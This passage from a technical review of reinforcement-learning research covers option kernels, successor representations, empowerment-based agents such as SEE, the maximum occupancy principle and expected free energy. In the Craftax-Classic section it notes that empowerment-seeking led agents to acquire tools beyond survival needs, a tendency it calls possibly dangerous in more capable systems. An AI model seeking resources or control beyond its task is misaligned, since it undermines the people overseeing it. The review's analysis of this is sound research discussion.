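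Two other competing methods, HIQL and SHARSA, learn a hierarchy during training, with a high-level policy that chooses subgoals or skills. With four cubes, the jumpy planner succeeded 67% of the time, SHARSA 9% and HIQL 0%. In the giant maze, the planner succeeded 79% of the time, SHARSA 56% and HIQL 65%. HIQL was slightly ahead in the medium maze, where a single policy already does well.

In the giant maze, the consistency rule reduced one measure of prediction error by 28% for one kind of policy, and fewer predicted jumps passed through walls. But it raised planning success by only about 5% in relative terms. The planner used jumps of roughly 50 to 100 steps, while the rule helped most with jumps longer than 200 steps.

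### Do occupancy predictions compose?

Ringstrom and Schrater argue that successor representations "do not compose with each other to form composite SRs". Taken literally, this is wrong. Farebrother and colleagues prove that the occupancy of a policy that switches at random is a weighted mixture of chained occupancies, one for each stage of the plan. Every link in the chain has the form

m₁₂(s″ | s) = Σ m₂(s″ | s′) m₁(s′ | s)

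where the sum runs over the states s′ in which the first policy might stop. This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, which Ringstrom and Schrater use to join their option kernels. It applies to any table that gives the probabilities of where the agent will end up, and random stopping turns an occupancy into such a table.

A narrower version of their claim still holds. An agent that switches at random does not switch *because* it has the key, so it may leave too early or stand next to the key for several steps. Frequent replanning partly compensates for this, and Farebrother and colleagues suggest that future work could let the chance of switching depend on the state. An option kernel describes the event itself and represents success and failure separately.

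Occupancies also mix probability with time. In the table for the path, the entries from the camp to the lake and from the camp to the door are both 0.5, although the agent visits the lake once and stays at the door forever. Dividing each entry by the destination's entry for itself removes the effect of repeat visits and gives 0.5 for the lake and 0.25 for the door. But 0.25 could mean a certain arrival after two steps or an even chance of arriving after one. Ringstrom and Schrater object to this ambiguity when they call the discount factor "inseparable" from the prediction.

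The difference matters when there is a deadline. Suppose an agent has enough water for six steps. One route to the door always takes eight steps, while another takes five but fails completely three times in ten. With γ at 0.9, the discounted chance of arriving is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 for the slow route and 0.7 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 for the fast one. If the agent ranks routes by this number, it takes the slow one and dies of thirst. If the arrival times were listed separately, it could compare them with its water supply and rule out the slow route.

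Designers can partly fix this by adding "door open" and "out of water" as states that the agent never leaves, so that the occupancies distinguish success from failure. But they would have to retrain the model to include the water, whereas Ringstrom and Schrater can, under certain conditions, attach a separate prediction about water to an existing kernel.

An agent with an exact and complete successor table can also recover the timing. Since S = (I − γP)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and P is the table of one-step transitions under the policy, the agent can calculate P = (I − S⁻¹)/γ and compute every arrival time from it. Ringstrom and Schrater describe a similar way to get a "makeshift" option kernel from a policy trained on reward, but they object that it takes an extra round of computation, which option kernels avoid. So reward doesn't make composition impossible, but recovering the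 timing this way requires a full table of transitions, which a neural network that generates possible robot positions doesn't provide.

Ringstrom and Schrater make two further objections to occupancies, and both are too strong. They consider it unrealistic to represent occupancies when the state has many variables. That is true of tables, but the jumpy models handle the continuous movements of a walking robot by sampling future states instead of listing them all. They also claim that occupancies play no role in forming useful hierarchies. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) argues instead that the successor representation could be the "natural substrate" for discovering options. Two points on either side of a wall may be close on a map but many steps apart, and the successor representation reflects the number of steps. Occupancies can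 therefore help an agent find good options, even if option kernels are better for checking whether a sequence of options will succeed.

### Learned options and the scale of the evidence

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOWL, an agent that is given a list of goals in order of difficulty, such as touching particular objects in an Atari game. It learns one option per goal, and later options can use earlier ones as steps. Its world model is a set of short programs, written by a language model, that predict which goals will be satisfied when an option stops. The next option needs a full state to start from, so the agent fills in the rest by sampling from similar states it has seen. Each option still learns from a reward for reaching its goal.

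In the game Private Eye, Piriyakulkij and colleagues moved their agent, AgentOWL, to an unfamiliar starting point, where its success rates on three goals it had already mastered were only 2%, 1% and 26%. After it learned one new option, for getting back to the usual starting point, it reached all three in every one of 100 attempts, with no further training on the goals themselves. They also trained it to put a red block on a green one from 15 starting layouts and tested it on a sixteenth. It succeeded in all 100 attempts, compared with 73% for a standard reinforcement learning method without options. In both tests, the agent clearly joined old skills in a new situation, though the sequences were short. It received a list of objects and positions instead of raw images, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues assume fewer than a hundred goals.

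Ringstrom and Schrater's demonstrations are smaller still. They take place in gridworlds, which are simple maps divided into squares, and the researchers supply the transition probabilities. Ringstrom and Schrater also acknowledge that the search for a sequence of options can grow exponentially. But their planner gives the probability that a whole plan will succeed. The jumpy models have the strongest results on long physical tasks, all in simulation, but they rank plans by expected reward without guaranteeing that any plan will work. AgentOWL falls in between, since it predicts success but not how long an option will take. None of these experiments combines learning from raw images with separate predictions of success, failure and timing.

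Farebrother and colleagues' subgoals are complete states, and AgentOWL receives its goals from outside. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) instead lets the agent find its own goals and makes them less specific. Someone who has just learned to ride a bicycle tries to recover the same speed and balance, but not the same weather or T-shirt. Similarly, when novelty suddenly rises, the agent works out which parts of the image caused it and creates an option for bringing about those parts again. An option for picking up a key then works wherever the other objects are. In three settings, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent explored better than one whose options tried to recreate the entire image.

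This design still uses reward in two ways. The agent rewards itself for reaching each subgoal while it practises the option, and it chooses between options by adding the outside reward each has earned to the value of exploring from where that option ends. If the outside reward is zero everywhere, the agent chooses based only on its search for novelty.

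## Valuing states by what they let the agent do: empowerment

An agent that searches for novelty loses interest in a place as it gets to know it. A planner that can join skills into long plans needs a more lasting reason to prefer one goal to another. Empowerment provides one by favoring states from which the agent has the most control over what happens next. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 to measure "how much control or influence" an agent has.

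### Counting distinguishable futures

In the original definition, the agent commits itself to a sequence of n actions, carries it out without reacting to anything on the way, and then observes the result. The empowerment of the starting state s is the capacity of the channel from the sequence to the observation:

Empₙ(s) = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Oₙ | s), over all ways p(a₁…aₙ) of choosing the sequence.

If the agent observes everything, Oₙ is simply the state it ends in.

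If every action works perfectly, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes its action sequences can produce. Left-then-right and right-then-left both return the agent to where it started, so they count as one outcome. An agent that can reach four different places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If it holds a key that opens up four more places, it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it is dead, every sequence has the same outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

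Unreliable actions reduce the total. Say the agent can jump to either of two ledges but lands on the wrong one 10% of the time. The capacity is one bit minus the uncertainty that remains after it has chosen:

1 − [0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9)] ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

An agent that lands on the wrong ledge one time in ten therefore loses nearly half its control, and one that does so five times in ten has none. But an agent that always landed on the wrong ledge would have the full bit, because it could reach either ledge by aiming for the other.

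*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes the measure as combining control and perception. An agent that can move objects behind its back gains no empowerment from that ability if it has no sensor there.

Fixed action sequences also understate what an agent can do in an unpredictable world. Someone who crosses an icy field with her eyes shut may end up anywhere, but if she can correct each slip, she will probably reach the side she chose. Later researchers therefore let the agent choose between policies that react to events. The agent's available actions still limit its empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives the upper limit as the number of steps times log₂ of the number of actions, so an agent with five actions can have at most about 7 bits of empowerment over three steps.

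Empowerment can replace a designer's reward, as in the task of balancing a pendulum. An engineer would normally reward the agent for keeping the pole upright. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, argued that the engineer could leave the reward out, because the transition probabilities alone make the upright position valuable. Near the top, gravity magnifies the difference between two small pushes, so the pole soon ends up in quite different positions, whereas near the bottom gravity pulls the pole back and the same pushes make little difference. An agent that always chooses the action leading to higher empowerment therefore swings the pole up and keeps it there. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, repeated the calculation for a pendulum and for a ball in a walled box. They found that empowerment was highest when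 the pendulum pointed straight up and when the ball was in the middle.

Jung, Polani and Stone claimed this only for some problems, typically those where the aim is to keep a system "alive" for as long as possible. In these problems, the states a designer would reward are also the states that keep the agent in control. Empowerment would not help an engineer who wanted the pole to hang still.

### An agent that keeps itself alive

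Ringstrom's self-preserving agent of 2022 has to keep its body alive. Its state includes physiological variables that change by their own rules, and if the agent fails to plan, they can put it in an absorbing state, which it can never leave. A reward designer has to decide how many points to subtract for death compared with, say, how many to add for finding treasure. Ringstrom doesn't have to, because an agent in an absorbing state has only one possible future and therefore 0 bits of empowerment.

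The agent looks for the plan with the largest expected empowerment gain between start and finish. In the errand with the key and the door, suppose there is now a spring where the agent can drink. The agent has 2 bits at the moment and would have 3 with the key. If it goes straight for the key, it has a 60% chance of getting there and otherwise dies of thirst, so the expected gain is

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 − 2 = −0.2 bits.

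If the agent drinks first, it is sure to reach the key and gains 3 − 2 = 1 bit. It therefore goes to the spring, although nobody has rewarded it for drinking.

All the plans start from the same state, so ranking them by gain is the same as ranking them by final empowerment. But the gain also shows whether a plan will leave the agent better or worse off than it is now. Ringstrom calls it "valence", the psychologists' word for how good or bad something feels. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025) summarises a talk in which he applied this idea to a traveller who loses a passport. On his account, the traveller's panic is a sudden drop in empowerment rather than a negative reward.

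### What a key is worth, and from how far away

The same subtraction puts a value on a possession. Ringstrom and Schrater compare two states that differ only in whether the agent has the key:

value of the key = Emp(state with the key) − Emp(same state without it)

In the errand, this is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The key's value also depends on the agent, and it is zero for an agent that can't reach the door.

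Ringstrom and Schrater calculated this value at every point of a small gridworld. When they counted sequences of three single steps, the key had value only close to the door. Anywhere else, the agent can reach the same squares in three steps with or without the key, so the key's value is exactly zero. Looking further ahead quickly requires too much computation, because five actions give 125 sequences of three steps but about 95 trillion of twenty.

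They solve this by counting sequences of options instead of single steps. A sequence of three options can cover a long journey, and an agent with five options has only 125 of these sequences to consider. The option kernels already contain the predictions the calculation needs. In the gridworld, the key had value everywhere on the map with this method. Without the key, the agent could perform only one task, so it had no choice of options and its empowerment was 0. Ringstrom and Schrater scaled each map separately, so the maps show where the key is valuable but not how many bits it adds compared with the single-step calculation.

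In the formula, the outcome of a sequence of options includes the time at which the sequence ends. This suits an agent with limited water, but it also means an agent can gain empowerment by having both a fast and a slow way to reach the same place.

Options have their own limitation, because the agent can only count the ones it has. If it has never learned to go through the door, it will find the key worthless, however much lies on the other side. Ringstrom's *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization* proposes using empowerment over options to generate goals for agents that learn throughout their lives. In the calculation above, however, empowerment chooses between goals for which the agent already has options. Something else has to supply new options, such as the search for surprising events that Bagaria and colleagues used.

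### Central places

Researchers had often noticed in small examples that empowerment is high in well-connected places. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove a general version. They consider every distribution over future states that the agent could bring about from its present state. An observer who doesn't know what the agent will choose has to make do with a single compromise prediction, q. Empowerment is the distance from the best compromise to the possibility p that lies furthest from it:

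Emp(s) = min over q of max over p of D(p ‖ q), where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p / q)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the agent can go to any of four places with certainty, the best compromise gives each a probability of ¼. Every choice is then log₂(1 / ¼) = 2 bits from that compromise, which agrees with the earlier count. An empowered state is central in the sense that the agent can reach very different futures from it.

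The state with the highest empowerment can be away from the middle of the map. In one gridworld, the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top gives access to parts of the grid that are otherwise closed. An agent that seeks empowerment picks up the key before it goes to the centre of the room. In another gridworld with a narrow door, an agent that looks far ahead finds the highest empowerment at the door itself. If the agent looks only a short way ahead, the middle of each side also scores highly.

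Ji, Levine and colleagues explain the doorway example in terms of the attempts an agent saves by choosing the right skill. An agent in the doorway needs two attempts on average to reach the left-hand room if it picks at random between "go left" and "go right", but only one if it chooses "go left". The saving is log₂ 2 − log₂ 1 = 1 bit. When skills have uncertain results, averaging such savings over all skills and destinations gives the state's empowerment.

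### Estimating empowerment from skills

These gridworlds are small enough to calculate empowerment exactly. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action to increase the mutual information, and the agent has to run it separately for every state. According to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), this takes too much computation for a robot to run while operating. Researchers later trained neural networks to estimate empowerment, but mostly in simple environments.

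*Scaling Empowered Agents*, which shares several authors with *The Geometry of Empowerment*, instead estimates empowerment through skill learning. A state must have high empowerment if the agent has many skills to choose from there and an observer could tell from the results which one it used. Ji and colleagues call their method SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment".

The agent has two policies. The "potential" policy takes it to states with high empowerment. The skill policy then takes over and receives a random vector z, which stays fixed for the rest of the episode. Each z is a skill, and training should make different skills lead to different futures.

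A classifier measures whether they do. It receives the state s₀ where the skill began and a later state s₊, and estimates how likely it is that each skill was responsible. The basic score for a skill is

log₂ [ q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z) ],

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place and q is the classifier's estimate. With eight equally likely skills, the score is log₂(1 / ⅛) = 3 bits if the classifier is certain of the right one, and 0 if it can do no better than guess. Ji and colleagues actually use a continuous range of skills, but the principle is the same. The average score can't exceed the information that the skills really transmit, because a poor classifier only loses information. That in turn can't exceed empowerment, which assumes the best possible skills:

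average score ≤ information that the learned skills transmit ≤ empowerment

Ji and colleagues call the middle quantity "effective" empowerment. Earlier skill-learning methods maximised something like it, usually from one starting point. Agents trained with those methods could go in many directions from where they were but had no policy for moving to a better starting point.

In each training episode, the potential policy acts for 100 steps. The agent then draws a skill at random and follows it for 300 steps in the robot tasks or up to 900 in the game. The skill policy learns from its scores. The agent estimates a state's empowerment by averaging the scores it expects from eight random skills. Standard reinforcement learning trains the potential policy to maximise the discounted sum of these estimates. Empowerment is therefore an intrinsic reward, and the agent benefits from every step it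 spends in an empowered state, whereas Ringstrom's agent considers only where a plan ends.

The guarantee that the estimate is a lower bound also assumes that the scores are predicted accurately. Neural networks only approximate the scores, so the agents' behavior matters as well as the reported number of bits.

### From a soccer ball to a crafting table

Ji and colleagues tested SEE on simulated robots and on a survival game. In two of the tasks, a four-legged "ant" robot moves in a walled arena that contains a ball. In BuilderBench, a robot gripper starts some distance from three cubes. The survival game, Craftax-Classic, is a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which a player can collect materials, make tools, eat, drink and fight. For each task, the researchers chose which variables the classifier would see, which determined the changes that would count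 as outcomes.

| Task | Variables that count | What the potential policy does | What the skills do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42, including joint angles and the ball | Walks to the centre of the arena and stays there | Spread out in different directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's two coordinates | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The cubes' nine coordinates | Moves behind the cubes and stays there | Knock them in different directions |
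| Craftax-Classic | The 12 features of the inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and make further tools |

Ant and AntSoccer use the same body in the same arena, but changing the list of variables was enough to send the agent to the ball instead of the centre.

Ji and colleagues also trained two older empowerment-seeking methods on the robot tasks. In Ant, both barely moved. In AntSoccer, neither reached the ball consistently, and one sometimes kicked it into a corner, where less can be done with it. In BuilderBench, they disturbed the cubes but didn't stay close to them. Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions of both methods because neither had complete public code. On the pendulum and the ball in a box, these versions behaved as earlier research had reported, which makes a simple programming error less likely. Both methods also consider fixed sequences of actions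 rather than skills that react to what happens, so the comparison tests that difference as well as the new way of estimating empowerment.

Craftax-Classic is the most ambitious test. At each step, the agent receives 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and chooses one of 17 actions. The game has a list of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, but the agent never sees this list. Ji and colleagues report that after a billion steps the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used only intrinsic motivation. In one episode, the potential policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to make a pickaxe, plant a tree, collect stone, build a furnace, sleep or defeat an enemy.

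The margin over earlier work is less certain than it looks. Ji and colleagues took the figure of 5.5 from another paper rather than running that method themselves. They describe the amount of training as the same, but their list of settings gives two billion steps of play per run. For each of those steps, the agent took another 0.9 steps in copies of the game to train the classifier. Even so, the average includes all five runs, and an agent without any outside reward learned to make tools it needed to make other tools.

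The evidence for the most striking behaviour is weaker. Early in training, an agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house for protection against enemies that come at night. Each of their main examples of behaviour comes from a single run. They also include pictures from the other four runs of the agent placing objects around itself, but they selected the episodes, so the pictures don't establish how often this happened.

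Agents also learned to dodge and kill enemies, as the theory predicts, because death ends an agent's control over its inventory. For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to craft anything complicated. Empowerment therefore gave agents a reason to acquire tools beyond what they needed to stay alive, a tendency that could be dangerous in a more capable system.

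### More bits, less behaviour

A robot could earn a high score without doing anything useful. Its joints can take a practically unlimited number of positions, so it could mark each skill by a slightly different twitch of one leg. A sensitive classifier would identify every skill, and the robot would never have to leave its corner. Ji and colleagues take two precautions in the robot tasks. They add random noise to the states that the classifier sees, which hides small movements, and they restrict its form to

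score of skill z = z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)] / τ.

Here φ is a learned description of a state and τ is a fixed scale. A skill scores well only if the state moves in that skill's own direction, so the agent does best by moving far.

Retraining the agent with one part of the design changed at a time tested how much each part mattered. With a more flexible classifier, the skills barely moved the ball in AntSoccer, and it visited 280 squares of the arena during training, compared with 539 for the standard version. In Ant, the flexible classifier gave a higher estimate of empowerment than the standard one, even though the robot behaved worse.

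Another change was to start each skill at the beginning of the episode instead of where the potential policy had left off. The skills were still meaningful, but the potential policy no longer reached the centre of the arena in Ant or the cubes in BuilderBench, because an agent can't judge how much it could do in a place where it has never tried its skills.

Ji and colleagues also had to choose how the classifier treats the starting state. Strictly, empowerment measures what skills add given the starting state. For the game, they trained the classifier on this strict version by copying a state and trying new skills from it. In Ant, the strict version left the agent stuck making tiny movements, so for the robot tasks they used a looser version that trains on pairs of states from anywhere along a skill's path. In the game, the looser version made the empowerment estimate collapse, although the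 agent still unlocked many achievements.

The way Ji and colleagues phase in the score raises a similar doubt. The full score rewards a match between the skill and the outcome, and subtracts the typical match for other skills. The subtraction makes the score an estimate of information, but it also discourages exploration, so they leave it out for the first 30% of training, bring it in gradually over the next 50%, and apply it fully only for the last 20%. When the subtraction was in place throughout, the agent learned far fewer achievements. Without any subtraction, it unlocked more than nine achievements, better than the main result, but its score no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment.

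So the agent with the most achievements did not maximise the best estimate of empowerment. Some of the success in Craftax-Classic probably comes from the exploration that the unfinished score encourages. The experiments show that an empowerment-based method can produce complicated behaviour in a large world, but they don't establish that more empowerment leads to more complicated behaviour.

### The choice of variables

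Empowerment depends on how someone describes the world, and twitching legs are one case of this general difficulty. If a designer divides one room of a gridworld into four squares, the agent's empowerment can rise by up to two bits even though the agent cannot do anything new. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats empowerment as a property of an agent's body in its environment for a given time horizon and resolution. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer has to provide a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state the agent should try to control, and add some noise to keep the capacity finite.

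In Craftax-Classic, measuring empowerment over the agent's inventory guides the agent partly as a reward would. Many of the game's achievements involve collecting or making things, and an agent that values being able to produce many different inventories has an obvious reason to do both. The researchers didn't specify that a pickaxe is better than a sapling, or in what order to get them, but they did specify that the agent should consider its inventory rather than, for example, its position on the map.

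They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent that seeks control over its health has a reason to learn how to lower it. This is a difficulty for Ringstrom and Schrater, who count the agent's internal needs among the things it should be able to control. As long as their agent stays alive, it values being able to become either thirsty or refreshed as much as being able to reach either side of a river. Empowerment explains why an agent should avoid death, but not why it should prefer comfort to discomfort when both leave it equally free.

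One response is to let the agent learn which variables matter. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* reports that agents trained to maximise empowerment form descriptions of the world that leave out whatever is irrelevant to control. A robot with a camera could learn this way to ignore passing clouds, but not its own twitches, which it controls perfectly. A designer still has to specify that the twitches don't matter, or add enough noise to hide them.

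### Options that nobody uses

Empowerment also counts options the agent will never use. A television with 1,024 channels gives its owner 10 bits of empowerment, even if she only watches one. Salge, Glackin and Polani stress that the pattern of choices that achieves the capacity differs from how an empowerment-driven agent acts. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* similarly describes it as a device for scoring a state, not a prediction of what anyone will do there.

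Supporters can reply that an agent often doesn't know yet what it will want. Salge, Glackin and Polani conjectured that empowerment would help with a wide range of later goals, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a limited version of this. In its setup, an agent learns a set of skills, then receives a reward function with each state's reward drawn independently at random, and picks the skill that earns the most. If the world has finitely many states, the agent's expected reward has a minimum proportional to the information its skills transmit. For skills that transmit 2 bits, this minimum is about 0.69 when each state's reward has mean 0 and variance equal to the number of states.

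But a higher minimum doesn't always mean a higher reward. The same paper gives a case where an agent can go either to a place from which it reaches two destinations reliably or to one from which it reaches three less reliably. The first place provides more empowerment, but the second provides more reward on average. The guarantee doesn't hold in a continuous world, where an agent might have any number of skills that all end within a millimetre of each other. A reward that varies smoothly from place to place would be almost the same for all of them.

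The assumption that every state is equally likely to be rewarding is also unrealistic. A control room with a thousand working light switches gives a hungry person far more empowerment than a kitchen with one loaf of bread, but she should go to the kitchen, however many switches are added. *The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that when rewards favour some states over others, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit for later tasks is close to zero. The agent needs some information about which states are likely to be rewarding, and empowerment doesn't provide it.

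Acting on an option can also use it up. Ji, Levine and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of empowerment with a hiker who climbs a mountain because many trails lead down from the peak. A hiker who wants only potential empowerment will stay at the top, since every trail leads to a place with fewer choices. In SEE, the agent switches from gathering materials to using them because the researchers change its policy after 100 steps. Ringstrom and Schrater's agent has no such switch. It will spend its last coin on a meal only if being fed opens up more possibilities than the coin did. If it has a key and plenty of water, it might well stop in the doorway, where it can reach both sides, and never go through.

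## Two other intrinsic objectives: varied futures and expected free energy

The maximum occupancy principle gives an agent credit for using its options, not just for keeping them open, as it would by stopping in a doorway. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent's goal is to act in as many different ways, and pass through as many different states, as it can over its whole future. Food and safety matter because the agent has to stay alive to keep acting.

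### Variety as an objective

At each step, the agent earns more for a less likely action and for a less likely result:

R = Σ γᵗ [ −α log₂ π(aₜ | sₜ) − β log₂ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

The sum runs over all future steps t. The weight α, which must be positive, sets how much variety in actions counts, and β, which can be 0, does the same for variety in the states that follow. With both weights at 1, an action that the agent takes half the time earns 1 bit, and one that it takes a quarter of the time earns 2 bits. The agent can't profit by always taking the "unlikely" action, because that action would then be certain and earn nothing. What it earns on average is entropy:

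V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

"Unlikely" here means improbable under the agent's policy and the transition probabilities, not rarely visited, so familiar places stay attractive to the agent.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the logarithm is the only smooth measure that gives more credit for rarer steps and adds up along a path. For example, two steps with a probability of ½ earn 1 bit each, and the path they form, with a probability of ¼, earns 2 bits. The proof treats an action and its result as one event, so it covers only the case where both have equal weight. The designer has to choose any unequal weights, as in the main simulations, which set β to 0.

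The formula contains no penalty for death. A dead agent has one "action", staying dead, and one state to follow it, so it earns 0 bits at every step from then on. Suppose that a living agent always has two equally good actions. It earns 1 bit per step, which adds up to 10 bits with γ at 0.9. If it is now starving and has to choose between food and a dead end, the best policy with α = 1 and β = 0 gives each action a probability proportional to

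2^(γV(s′)),

where s′ is the state it leads to. Food gets a weight of 2⁹ = 512 and death a weight of 2⁰ = 1, so the agent eats with a probability of 512/513. To an observer, it would seem to have the goal of eating. But its caution depends on how far ahead it looks. With γ at 0.5, its future life is worth only 2 bits, the weights are 2 and 1, and it chooses death one time in three.

### Four rooms and a cat

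In one simulation, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent in a gridworld of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agent could move in eight directions or stay still. It lost a unit of energy at every step and died when it had none left. They compared three agents: one that maximised the variety of its actions, one that maximised the food it found, and one that moved at random. The food-maximising agent also took random actions, just often enough to live as long as the variety-seeking one.

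Over episodes of 50,000 steps, the variety-seeking agent visited every square, except when the food provided little energy. The food-maximising agent spent most of its time near one food source, and the random agent died before seeing much of the grid. When the variety-seeking agent ran low on energy, its movements became almost completely predictable and it went straight to the food.

Another simulation had a mouse, a cat that chased it, a home the cat couldn't enter, and a single food source. The mouse often teased the cat, led it around an obstacle, and reached the food while the cat was still behind. When the mouse maximised variety, it circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse that received a reward of 1 for every step it survived strongly preferred one direction, with clockwise circles reaching 90% of the total.

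These comparisons show that variety-seeking can produce sensible behaviour, but they are weaker evidence against reward-based agents than they appear. The other agents were not rewarded for variety, so finding one good route and keeping to it was not a failure. Taking random actions at a fixed rate is also a poor way to produce variety, because the agent takes them as often next to the cat as at home. A closer comparison would be with an agent that receives both a reward and a bonus for the entropy of its actions, as in the reinforcement learning method soft actor-critic. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used soft actor-critic, with all rewards set to zero, to train a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to stay on its feet, walk around, and sometimes jump and spin.

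### The coin-toss room

The maximum occupancy principle and empowerment both reward open futures, but they can give very different values to the same place. For example, a room might have two buttons and a lamp, with the same fair coin deciding whether the lamp turns red or green whichever button the agent presses. The colour is uncertain by 1 bit both before and after the agent chooses a button. Empowerment is the most information that the agent's choice can carry into the later state, so here it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. An agent that presses each button half the time has 1 bit of action variety, and the coin adds 1 bit of state variety. With both weights at 1, the maximum occupancy principle therefore gives the room 2 bits per press.

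Changing the wiring separates the three quantities:

| Wiring | Empowerment | Action variety | State variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons toss the same coin | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One button gives red, the other green | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both buttons give red | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

An agent that counts only action variety values the three rooms equally. It scores 1 bit for choosing between two buttons that do the same thing, so listing one action twice can make a place more attractive to it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative β would approximate empowerment. With β at −1, the total equals empowerment in the first two rooms, but in the third it is 1 bit when empowerment is 0.

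They also built a larger version of the coin-toss room by making one of their four rooms noisy, so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a larger β spent more time in the noisy room. Agents that looked further ahead spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food from it.

In another gridworld, the agent shared the space with a pet that moved at random, and could open or close a fence with a lever. When β was 0, the fence was open about half the time. When β was 1, the agent almost always left it open, giving up use of the lever so that the pet could roam. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism. But the formula counts any unpredictable change in the state, so the agent would have the same reason to free a machine that rolled dice.

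### Expected free energy

An agent that seeks only variety has no reason to choose between equally varied futures. In active inference, a theory that developed from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, the agent has a world model and a preference distribution C, which gives each state a probability in the future that the agent would like. For example, C might give "door open" a probability of 0.9 and "door shut" a probability of 0.1. The agent may not see the whole state, so it has to infer the hidden parts from its observations.

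Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define the expected free energy of a plan as

G = D(Q ‖ C) + E[ H(O | S) ],

and the agent looks for the plan with the lowest G. Q is the distribution of future states that it predicts under the plan. The first term, called risk, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted future from the preferred one. The second, called ambiguity, is how uncertain the observations O would be even if the agent knew the state S. A plan that leads through fog has high ambiguity.

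Minimizing risk can lead an agent to choose a less reliable plan. Suppose the agent's preferences assign a 90% probability to the door being open. A plan that opens the door 90% of the time matches these preferences exactly, so its risk is 0, while a plan that always opens it has a risk of log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits. If there is no ambiguity, the agent chooses the first plan.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, state the preferences over observations instead, which makes the agent's two motives easier to see:

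G = −E[ log₂ C(o) ] − expected information gain

The first term is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The information gain is how far the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. If a key is equally likely to be in either of two jars, a plan that includes looking in one gains 1 bit. Halving an outcome's probability under C adds 1 bit to the first term, so the agent would accept an outcome half as probable under C in exchange for the look. Once it knows where the key is, a second look gains nothing, so it chooses by its preferences alone.

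### Preferences and reward

The preferences in C may be reward in another form, since the two are easy to convert. Given any reward R(s), a designer can set

C(s) ∝ 2^(kR(s)),

where a larger k makes the preferences sharper. The logarithm of C is then the reward, apart from its scale and a constant. Da Costa and colleagues, who include Friston, accept that log preferences and reward functions are interchangeable. They also prove that, as k grows without limit, any plan with the lowest expected free energy has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie and the agent sees the whole state, it chooses the one with the most varied future states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues add that, in a deterministic world with discounting, the active inference agent they simulated is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive.

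Da Costa and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning starts from the aim of maximising reward, while active inference starts by describing systems that keep themselves intact over time. The objectives also differ unless k is unlimited. In the door example, an agent that received log₂ C as its reward would choose the certain plan, but the active inference agent chooses the unreliable one. This difference is little help to a designer who only wants the door open.

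Whether the agent maximises reward also depends on how it plans. The standard version of active inference scores each first action by combining the scores of every sequence that could follow, including those the agent would have no reason to choose later. Da Costa and colleagues show that this version is sure to maximise reward only when it plans a single step ahead. A newer version, sophisticated inference, works backward from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step. With unlimited k, it maximises reward over any finite number of steps because it does the same calculation as a reward-maximising planner. Both results assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers the hidden state exactly.

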